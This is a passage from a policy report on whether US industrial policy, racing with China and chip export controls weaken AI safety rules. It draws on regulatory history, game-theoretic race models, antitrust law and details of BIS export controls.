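| Industrial policy (28) | 50.3 | 46.9 | 40.8 |
| National security (19) | 45.9 | 50.0 | 42.4 |
| Safety (20) | 49.4 | 54.6 | 52.7 |
| Civil and human rights (14) | 45.7 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Antitrust (10) | 39.0 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

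People who write industrial policy seldom bring up safety. The industrial-policy texts score lower on safety than on any of the other four subjects, and only the antitrust texts, some of which are more than a century old, have lower safety scores. But the safety texts score almost as high on industrial policy as the industrial-policy texts do, so people who write safety policy seem to address investment and jobs too.

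I would not lean on these numbers very hard, to put it in the first person that such caveats usually deserve.

Sixteen of the 28 industrial-policy texts are short sections of Trump's AI Action Plan, and short texts have fewer passages that might match a definition. Excluding the plan's sections from both groups raises the average safety scores to 43.7 for industrial-policy texts and 55.2 for safety texts, so a gap remains. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, also plans a public computing cluster and appears in both groups. It scores 55.3 on safety in one group and 43.9 in the other. The researchers may have scored different parts of the law, but the difference is nearly as large as the gap between the groups.

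Biden's data-centre order has the highest safety score of the 28, at 49.8, and Trump's replacement scores 41.4. Length may also explain some of the difference, since Biden's order fills 21 pages of the Federal Register and Trump's fills four, and Trump's scores lower on all five subjects.

### What a laboratory would agree to

Governments may leave safety out of these deals because they don't care about it, or because they lack the bargaining power to demand it. A firm accepts a condition only if the deal still leaves it better off than its alternatives would.

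The most a government can ask for in safety duties is the difference in value between its own offer and the laboratory's next best one. Suppose a laboratory values a federal site with quick permits at $2 billion, and the safety duties attached to it would cost $500 million. If the laboratory has nowhere else to build, it accepts, and the government could have asked for almost four times as much. But if a private landowner in Texas offers a site worth $1.8 billion with no duties attached, the federal site is worth only $200 million more, which is less than the duties cost, so the laboratory goes to Texas.

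Whether a laboratory accepts a duty in exchange for state funding also depends on the kind of duty. Guards and quarterly reports have a small, predictable cost. A duty to hold back any model that fails a safety test may cost nothing for years and then cost billions. If the laboratory sees a 5 percent chance of losing a product worth $20 billion, the expected cost is $1 billion, so it will refuse this duty even when offered enough funding to make it hire the guards. Bargaining therefore tends to secure the cheap conditions but not the one that would stop a dangerous release.

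The leading laboratories can build elsewhere. A week after Biden's order, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, starting on a private site in Abilene, Texas. Luuk Schmitz's guide *Industrial Policy Conditionality* warns that badly designed social conditions can make taking part too burdensome, and a company with Stargate's backers can decline more easily than most.

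The government could ask for more if it controlled something companies could not get elsewhere, such as a connection to an overloaded power grid. It could also make companies compete for a few good sites and award them to the companies with the best safety plans. A statute does not depend on this bargaining power, because a company that wants to do business in the United States cannot opt out of it.

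### Agencies that promoted what they policed

The argument that state support makes regulators gentler rests mostly on history, above all that of the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible for both encouraging the new industry and licensing its reactors for safety.

The commission's two jobs soon conflicted. In 1956 a group led by the utility Detroit Edison applied to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, on Lake Erie about thirty miles from Detroit. The commission's safety advisers reported that they lacked the information to be sure it could run safely there. The commission issued a construction permit anyway and tried to keep the report from the public. Trade unions sued, and in 1961 the Supreme Court sided with the commission. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and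 some of the fuel melted, but no one was injured.

In the early 1970s, engineers at the government's laboratories doubted that the emergency cooling systems in ordinary reactors would work. The Atomic Energy Commission had discouraged them from saying so, but their doubts came out during long public hearings. Congress lost patience and in 1974 split the commission, giving licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and promotion to a separate agency.

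The Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, overruled its safety advisers on the Fermi 1 reactor when they had good reason to worry. This conflict of interest made its rules weaker than they should have been, but the commission still ran a licensing system with published rules, hearings and appeals to the courts, which is far more than AI developers face today. A promoter also has its own reasons to fear accidents, since one disaster could end the industry.

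A presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident found that the agency's old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator after the split. Regulation then became much stricter, though probably more because of the accident than the split. People later complained instead that a regulator with no stake in nuclear power had little reason to approve any. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to revise its mission so that licensing would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

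The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a similar double mandate from 1958. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. Three months earlier, an internal FAA report had suggested making the airline requalify for its certificate, which would in effect have grounded it. Later that year, Congress removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation. This did not stop the agency from deferring to Boeing before the 737 MAX crashes two decades later.

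The Minerals Management Service had a financial conflict of interest. It leased the seabed to oil companies and collected billions of dollars a year from them, while also inspecting their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. The Interior Department eventually split the service's leasing, revenue and safety work among separate bodies. The revenue gave officials a reason to keep drilling going, but the service also had only about sixty inspectors for several thousand offshore facilities, so an independent agency that small might have missed the danger too.

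All these cases are failures. Congress rarely splits up an agency that both promotes and regulates an industry unless something has gone wrong, so the cases show how the conflict between the two roles can do harm but are weak evidence of how often it does.

### Washington's stakes in the AI boom

*When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) provides more systematic evidence on public ownership. It compared publicly and privately owned facilities in the United States and found that the public ones broke clean-air and drinking-water laws more often, and that regulators were less likely to penalise them. Governments owned those facilities outright, though, so the finding may not apply to a minority stake in a chipmaker.

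The federal government took about 61 percent of General Motors in the 2009 bailout and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later, the company began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, a defect eventually linked to 124 deaths. The safety regulator had already passed up a chance to investigate in 2007, before the bailout, so government ownership doesn't explain its initial inaction, even though the timing of the recall looks bad.

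Washington's stake in Intel gives it little control. When Intel announced the deal, it said the government would take no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters. As part of the deal, the government also gave up the profit-sharing and repayment terms on $2.2 billion that Intel had already received under the CHIPS Act. A "golden share" like the one in US Steel would be a better way to impose safety duties, but Washington has used that one to protect domestic production.

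No federal stake in a frontier developer seems to have been announced by early December 2026, but it is hard to be certain because there is no official list of holdings. If the government bought one, it would be judging the safety of a product whose sales it profited from, and rival developers would have reason to doubt that the same rules applied to everyone.

The Commerce Department already resembles the Atomic Energy Commission in some ways. It negotiates share purchases, subsidises data centres and promotes exports of American AI, and its secretary also oversees CAISI, which tests the models. When the department renamed the AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, it also told the centre to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Unlike the commission, CAISI cannot license anything, so it cannot go easy on anyone. The conflict would matter more if CAISI gained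 real authority. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for CAISI to be the main federal institution for frontier AI safety, and some bills in Congress would put a regulator in the same department.

Even a separate regulator would answer to politicians who want the boom to continue. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised American GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent including the effect of the accompanying rise in the stock market. These figures are small for one of the largest peacetime investment booms in the country's history because most of the money goes on imports. But politicians who fear causing a crash may care more about share prices than about GDP.

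Dependence on AI should also make a government more afraid of an AI disaster, just as the nuclear industry's promoters had reason to fear a meltdown. But a strict rule has immediate drawbacks, which companies will point out loudly, while the disaster may never come or may happen under a later administration. I suspect this asymmetry weakens regulation more than any government shareholding does.

### OpenAI's industrial policy and its critics

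AI companies have begun to propose their own industrial policies. In April 2026, OpenAI published a paper of ideas for preparing society for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the most capable people. OpenAI's announcement, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and offers research grants of up to $100,000 to people who develop them.

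Most of the paper concerns money and work. It proposes a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and it would shift taxes from labour towards corporate profits and capital gains. Unemployment support would expand automatically when measures of disruption passed a set threshold. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) also lists faster development of the electricity grid among the proposals, and OpenAI itself would benefit from this. On safety, the paper supports model evaluations, incident reporting and audits, and says market forces alone are not enough.

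Critics doubted that OpenAI meant what its paper proposed. Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a 'New Deal'*, reports that some called the paper a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, compares the paper's audit proposals with California's SB 1047, which OpenAI had opposed when the bill had a chance of becoming law. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age* also raises the suspicion of self-interest but calls the paper more ambitious than anything public officials had produced.

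The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, objects to the whole approach. In CEI's *Welcome to the Machine*, Clyde Wayne Crews Jr. argues that OpenAI's plan would entangle business and government, producing "misalignment by design". He says subsidies and partnerships favour a few dominant firms, which can also afford the cost of paperwork that would drive out smaller rivals. He adds that alarm about AI can benefit those same firms. Crews considers government the more dangerous user of AI. He would ban federal AI subsidies, cut back federal agencies' own use of AI, and rely on insurance, contracts and competition to manage risk.

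The history of nuclear power and offshore drilling supports Crews's worry about entanglement more than it supports his remedy of ending subsidies. In the 1950s private insurers would cover only about $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, so in 1957 Congress added $500 million of public cover and capped the industry's liability. Insurers may be just as reluctant to cover an AI catastrophe. Ending subsidies would remove the government's financial interest in AI companies, but it would also remove the conditions the government can attach to them, and Crews does not want a safety regulator to replace those conditions.

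OpenAI's wealth fund could extend the conflict of interest to every voter. If the fund held shares in AI companies, a rule that delayed a profitable model would reduce the value of voters' stake in the fund. Investing across the whole economy would weaken this effect, though less so if AI companies made up most of the market.

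## Does the race for national advantage weaken safety rules?

Politicians with no stake in an AI company may still refuse to regulate it because they expect a rival country to press ahead. They argue that safety takes time, that the first country to build very powerful AI will gain a large advantage, and that a government that slows its own companies gives this advantage away. Competition does reward developers for taking risks, but this is a much better argument against rules that bind only some competitors than against rules that bind all of them.

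### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of the argument in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

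A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, and both know this. Without a rival, A would take every precaution, but B can win the race by setting its safety level more than 0.3 below A's. If enmity is 0.5 and A chooses a safety level of 0.6, B would have to go just below 0.3 to win. Winning would then be worth about 0.3 to B, and letting A win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so B has no reason to try. If A were any safer, B would try, so A settles on 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster.

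If enmity is 1, B gets nothing from A's success and will take almost any risk to win. A can then maintain a safety level of only 0.3, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. In general, when all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the level of enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

The table shows the average chance of disaster over all possible capabilities when µ = 1, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

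| | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely here. In the first column, every team chooses a level of precaution s = µ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, so doubling either one halves their precautions. Information also adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

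Adding teams can lower the chance of disaster when capability matters far more than risk-taking (a high µ) and teams know only their own capability. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, the chance falls from about 2.1 percent with two teams to about 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

People seem to behave somewhat like the teams in the model. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. They also responded to their opponent's last move, which the teams in the model cannot do because they choose only once. Volunteers in a game are very different from governments, but the result suggests that a country that believes it is losing will be the hardest to persuade to accept safety rules.

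### What a rule does to the race

Armstrong and colleagues left governments out of their model, but it can easily include a legal minimum. If both A and B must keep a safety level of at least 0.75, B's best possible score is 0.6 − 0.75 = −0.15. A can beat that while taking every precaution, with a score of 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The rule makes A, the leader, safer than the law requires because B can no longer cut safety far enough to overtake it.

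If the same rule binds only A, A's best score is 0.15, and B wins with a safety level just under 0.45, so the chance of disaster is about 55 percent. That is lower than the original 70 percent when enmity is 1, but higher than the original 40 percent when enmity is 0.5. In both cases A loses the race, which is what opponents of national regulation fear.

However, companies in the same country also race one another, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do in the United States. Suppose A has an American rival with a capability of 0.85 as well as the foreign rival B at 0.6, and enmity is 1. The American rival is so close that A can adopt a safety level of only 0.05 without losing its lead. An American rule binding both American companies could raise that to almost 0.3 without letting B win. The chance of disaster would still be terrible, but it would fall from 95 percent to a little over 70 percent.

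A country that is ahead of its foreign rivals in AI can give up some of its lead for safety, and the larger the lead, the more it can give up. A national rule can therefore provide only part of the safety needed, because the size of the country's lead limits how strict the rule can be.

Subsidies can also change the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers who compete while paying for both computing power and safety. In this model, subsidising a developer that takes safety much more seriously than its competitors typically makes the outcome safer, but subsidising one that takes it only somewhat more seriously often makes the outcome more dangerous. A government that wants to back the most responsible developer would therefore need to know how much more responsible it is than its competitors.

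### Does safety cost speed?

In the model, every gain in safety costs the same amount of competitive position. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, rejects this assumption. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and argues that it rests on three mistaken assumptions:

1. A lead gained through deregulation will last.
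2. Regulation slows innovation substantially.
3. Being ahead without safeguards makes a country more secure.

Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safety for speed may gain only a few months' advantage. This is a good reason not to expect lasting dominance. But it can also be an argument against regulation, because a country whose rivals catch up that quickly could lose its lead during even a short pause.

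Abiri draws mainly on environmental law to address the second assumption. A review cited in the article found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. Abiri goes further and credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. This overstates the standards' role, since both companies also received government support.

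Europe has stricter technology laws than the United States and far fewer large technology companies, so it is the usual example for people who say that regulation holds companies back. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that the gap comes from Europe's fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, bankruptcy laws that punish failure, and difficulty attracting foreign talent, not from its technology laws. The timing supports this view, because Google and Amazon dominated their markets long before the EU's main data-protection law took effect in 2018.

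But in a 2022 study of Google's app store, Rebecca Janssen and colleagues estimated that that law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. Regulation can therefore reduce innovation without being the reason a whole continent fell behind. The effect on small app makers is also a poor guide to the effect on frontier developers, which can easily afford lawyers.

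How much a safety rule slows AI development depends on the rule. Biden's reporting scheme would hardly have slowed anyone down. Guarding a model's weights against theft might even help a country stay ahead, because a rival that steals the weights gets the model without having to develop it. Only rules that require developers to delay or withhold a model are certain to slow them down.

Even safety rules that slow research may delay a laboratory less than expected. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, a laboratory that puts half its computing power into research gets through this period in 18 months. If it halves that share, it takes about 22 months, because the supply of computing power keeps growing and a slower laboratory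 has more of it in the later stages. These figures depend on assumed growth rates, but it is plausible that halving research effort need not double the time required.

### Rules in the wrong place

Governments that are afraid to slow down their leading developers may prefer to regulate the companies that use AI models. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could make AI less safe. In their economic model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist company adapts it for a particular use. Both invest in safety because safer products earn more.

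As a simple example, suppose each company earns an amount equal to the final product's safety level and pays half the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 1 unit of safety and the product reaches 2. If a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach at least 1.8, the developer can stop investing in safety, because the specialist must add all 1.8 units itself. The developer's profit rises from 1.5 to 1.8, the specialist's falls from 1.5 to 0.18, and the product's safety falls from 2 to 1.8.

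A stricter requirement of 2.5 would have worked because the specialist would have lost money meeting it alone, so the developer would have had to contribute. A minimum for the developer would also have stopped it from leaving all the work to the specialist. In the full model, which includes performance as well as safety, Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen standards for both companies can improve safety and performance and leave both companies better off.

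*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a similar market in which several companies compete to sell products built on one developer's model. In this market, minimum standards never reduce total investment in safety, whether they apply to the developer or to the companies. The companies invest less when the developer invests more, but not by enough to lower the total. However, very strict standards reduce profits and could slow the adoption of AI or drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference in results to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler cost formula and leaving out direct competition between the companies.

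So it is uncertain whether weak rules on the users of AI backfire. A minimum standard on the developer does not do the same damage in either paper, so a government worried about backfiring should start with one. Both papers also assume that companies invest in safety because it is profitable, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. Most victims of a catastrophe would not be customers of the company that caused it, so the market gives developers less reason to prevent one.

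### The argument in politics

In February 2025 Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The next month, AI companies sent the Trump administration their suggestions for its AI Action Plan. Abiri quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and Google's statement that "policy decisions will determine the outcome" of a global competition. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but it never became law. Its supporters also warned of losing to China.

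The same rivalry can also be used to argue for safety measures. Anthropic's submission to the Action Plan also stressed competition with China, but asked the government to test AI models for national-security risks. Still, the race favours policies that officials can describe as helping to win it.

International statements changed too. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, published principles for "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". Its leaders' statement of June 2025, *AI for Prosperity*, used the phrase "secure, responsible and trustworthy" instead, and was mostly about getting businesses to adopt AI. Dropping the word "safe" proves little, since governments can do the same work under another name. Britain, for example, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the institute went on testing models.

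The clearest case came in May 2026, when President Trump postponed signing an order on government reviews of the most advanced models because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead. He signed an order less than two weeks later, Newsday reported. It allowed the government to examine models for security risks for up to a month before release, but only if the developer agreed. Fear of losing the race therefore briefly delayed even a voluntary scheme, but its larger effect was probably to keep the scheme voluntary.

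By September, some lawmakers and technology executives were calling for a slower pace. Trump replied that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", because "we're leading China by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a big lead allows a team to take more precautions, but Trump treated it as a reason to take fewer. If being behind is also a reason to hurry, then no position in the race justifies a safety rule.

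### Agreements between countries

A common international rule would answer the main objection to national ones, but the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, distrust each other's motives. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei urged Washington to work with China on slowing AI development. Fortune's *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the American debate "fear-mongering", and that some in China saw the proposals as an American attempt to stay ahead. An agreement to slow down tends to preserve whatever lead exists when the parties sign it, so the country that is behind has reason to be suspicious.

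Trump and Xi Jinping did agree that month to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. When they met again in Shenzhen in November, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A channel could help in an emergency, but it does not limit the AI systems either country builds.

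On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The missing signatories would matter more if the Call were strict. Because it requires so little, signing puts a company at almost no disadvantage, but the Call also does little to slow the race.

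Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, urged countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A year is very short for a treaty. In 1961 the UN General Assembly called for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. Still, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed it despite their bitter rivalry, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

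*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines when two countries might accept a moratorium out of self-interest. In its model, a country gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is small, losing is nearly as good as winning, so neither country has much reason to risk a disaster. Politicians who describe AI as a contest for permanent dominance signal to their rivals that W is large, which makes an agreement harder to reach even if they are wrong.

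### Agreements between companies

The leading American companies could also slow down together, and many people inside them want that option. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Altman said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A security breach at the AI company Hugging Face had just led OpenAI to pause its model training.

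A company that slows down alone achieves much less. Gan compares three racing laboratories with the same three under a common rule that limits how much of their computing power goes into research. Each laboratory weighs the cost of another month's delay against the risk the delay removes. Under the common rule, a month is worth waiting if it reduces the accumulated risk by at least 0.25 percent. In the race, a laboratory wants a reduction of about 8.3 percent, for two reasons:

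- It counts only the third of the danger that affects its own interests, so it wants three times the reduction, or 0.75 percent.
- It could lose the market to its two rivals, which adds another 7.5 percent.

Gan starts from a scenario in which full-speed racing has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The common rule cuts this to about 6 percent and lengthens the period from 18 to 69 months. If one laboratory adopts the same limit alone, its rivals cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57 percent. If full-speed racing instead has a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule cuts it to about 4 percent.

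These figures are not forecasts. Gan set the strength of commercial competition to make racing laboratories spend half their computing power on research, so the model is not independent evidence that competition is this strong. The difference between the results of one company's restraint and those of a common rule is more informative than either figure alone.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. It does not impose a common pace, and it fails the test of enforceability because it has no penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was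 only "a start". Gan adds that better safety work can encourage companies to speed up. If every laboratory in the model raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, racing laboratories also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 percent.

Whether companies need a binding rule depends on their incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by racing whatever the others do, so promises to slow down won't hold without enforcement. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find that the prospects for cooperation in the AI race may be better than that. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate, and a disaster would end both companies' profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high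 enough, only pacing is stable. In between, both are stable, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

In that middle range, talking can make a difference, because a company that trusts its rival to slow down wants to slow down as well. Fudenberg and Koh find that transparency also helps sustain pacing, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before anyone responds if it can hide its latest models. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose once and cannot respond to each other. Real companies often change their plans, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to monitoring a slowdown.

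The Sherman Act of 1890, a US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement among AI companies to release products more slowly can look like one. An article in Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law discourages these companies from cooperating on safety. It also quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

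Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Similar public statements by competitors are weak evidence of a conspiracy, and courts usually require more. But because winning plaintiffs in antitrust cases can collect three times their losses, even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives out of safety talks with competitors.

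The retreat from neoliberal ideas could help safety here. From the 1970s, American courts increasingly judged business conduct by its effect on prices and output, on the theory that competition serves the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The engineers had argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Advocates of pacing likewise believe that competition to build frontier AI is itself harmful.

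A government that no longer assumes competition is always good can approve exceptions to antitrust law. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. To use it for a slowdown in AI development, the government would have to argue that the slowdown serves national defence, which would be difficult under a president who considers speed essential to it.

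There are good reasons to keep any antitrust exception narrow. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of having agreed for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers had presented the arrangement as cooperation on a public problem, but the government said it delayed the solution. AI companies could likewise use safety talks to protect their profits or keep out newcomers. In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Gan suggests separating agreements on safety standards and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, though the two are hard to separate when slower research means fewer new products.

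An antitrust waiver would only allow companies to agree on limits, and any of them could later withdraw. A law that set the same limits for every developer would bind them all, and it would largely avoid the antitrust problem because companies that obey a law are not conspiring with one another.

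## Have chip export controls helped safety rules or taken their place?

American law cannot set limits for developers in China, but since October 2022 the US government has limited the chips they train on through export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Enforcing these controls has produced tools a safety regulator could use, such as ways to find out where chips are and who is renting them. So far officials have used those tools almost entirely on foreigners. There is less evidence that chip controls have taken the place of safety laws.

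### How a chip control works

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs these controls, keeps a list of goods that sellers cannot send to certain destinations without a licence. For AI chips the main measure is "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Sellers need a licence to send China a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, has a TPP of about 36,000.

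A licence requirement can amount to a ban or to little more than paperwork, depending on how officials review applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse nearly all applications, while under case-by-case review an exporter that meets the stated conditions has a real chance of approval. Officials also consider who will use the chips, and they treat a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company as Chinese.

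The controls extend to chips made outside the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips using American software and machinery, which brings them under American law through the "foreign direct product rule". Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules risks a fine of up to $1 million and twenty years in prison, compared with $10,000 and one year under Biden's reporting scheme for AI developers.

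### From the first controls to the AI Diffusion Framework

The US export controls of October 2022 cut China off from the best AI chips and from much of the equipment for making them. The original threshold combined a chip's computing speed with the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed down the data exchange and sold China the A800 and H800 instead. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security switched to a threshold based on total processing performance, which measures computing speed alone. Nvidia then designed the H20, which computes slowly but has fast memory. Regulators who put a numerical threshold in a safety rule should expect companies to design around it in the same way.

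In its last week in office, the Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Under its AI Diffusion Framework, eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely, China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred, and each remaining country got an allocation equal to about 50,000 leading chips over three years. Companies could avoid the national limits by becoming "validated end users", which required meeting security standards at their data centres. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists checks on ownership, staff and suppliers, cybersecurity measures specific to AI, and compliance with FedRAMP High, the government's strictest standard for cloud services that hold its unclassified data.

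The framework also controlled model weights for the first time. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* explains that this covered closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken more than 10^26 operations. The same control limited what Chinese AI developers could rent because, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster*, BIS would presume that certain cloud services for them led to an illegal export of the resulting model.

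This control came closer to a safety rule than any other chip control, because it would have required good security around powerful models in much of the world. But it protected models only against theft and foreign misuse. A developer could train a dangerous model in Texas without testing it, and the control did not apply to developers that published their weights for anyone to download, in China or elsewhere.

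Companies had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the framework. The Trump administration announced on 13 May that it was withdrawing the framework, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. American companies and allied governments had protested against it. BIS promised a replacement but did not formally remove most of the old rule, including the control on weights, until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long period in which nobody was sure which parts still applied.

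### Selling chips to China

The administration changed its policy on chip sales to China several times in 2025. In April it required licences for Nvidia's H20 chip, which stopped sales, and in July it said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December Trump said that Nvidia could also sell China the much faster H200, in return for a 25 percent share.

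BIS set out the terms in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January 2026. It would review applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000, which lets in the H200 and keeps out the B200. The exporter had to certify that:

- the chips were below the performance limits;
- American customers would not have to wait longer for their own orders;
- shipments to China would not exceed half of what American customers had received of the same product;
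- the sale did not break the separate rules on military and other banned uses;
- the buyer would screen its own customers, to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely;
- an independent American laboratory would test each shipment.

These conditions show what Washington wanted in return for chips that Chinese companies could hardly get elsewhere. None concerns the safety of the models a buyer would train. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale, a stricter requirement than American law places on anyone who tests frontier models, but it checks only how fast the chips are.

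BIS also issued the rule without first inviting comments, because the 2018 export-control statute exempts it from the usual procedure. The statute blocks most ordinary lawsuits against agency decisions as well. Chip controls therefore fail the test of being open to court review, and an administration can drop them as quickly as it imposes them.

### The Megaspeed affair

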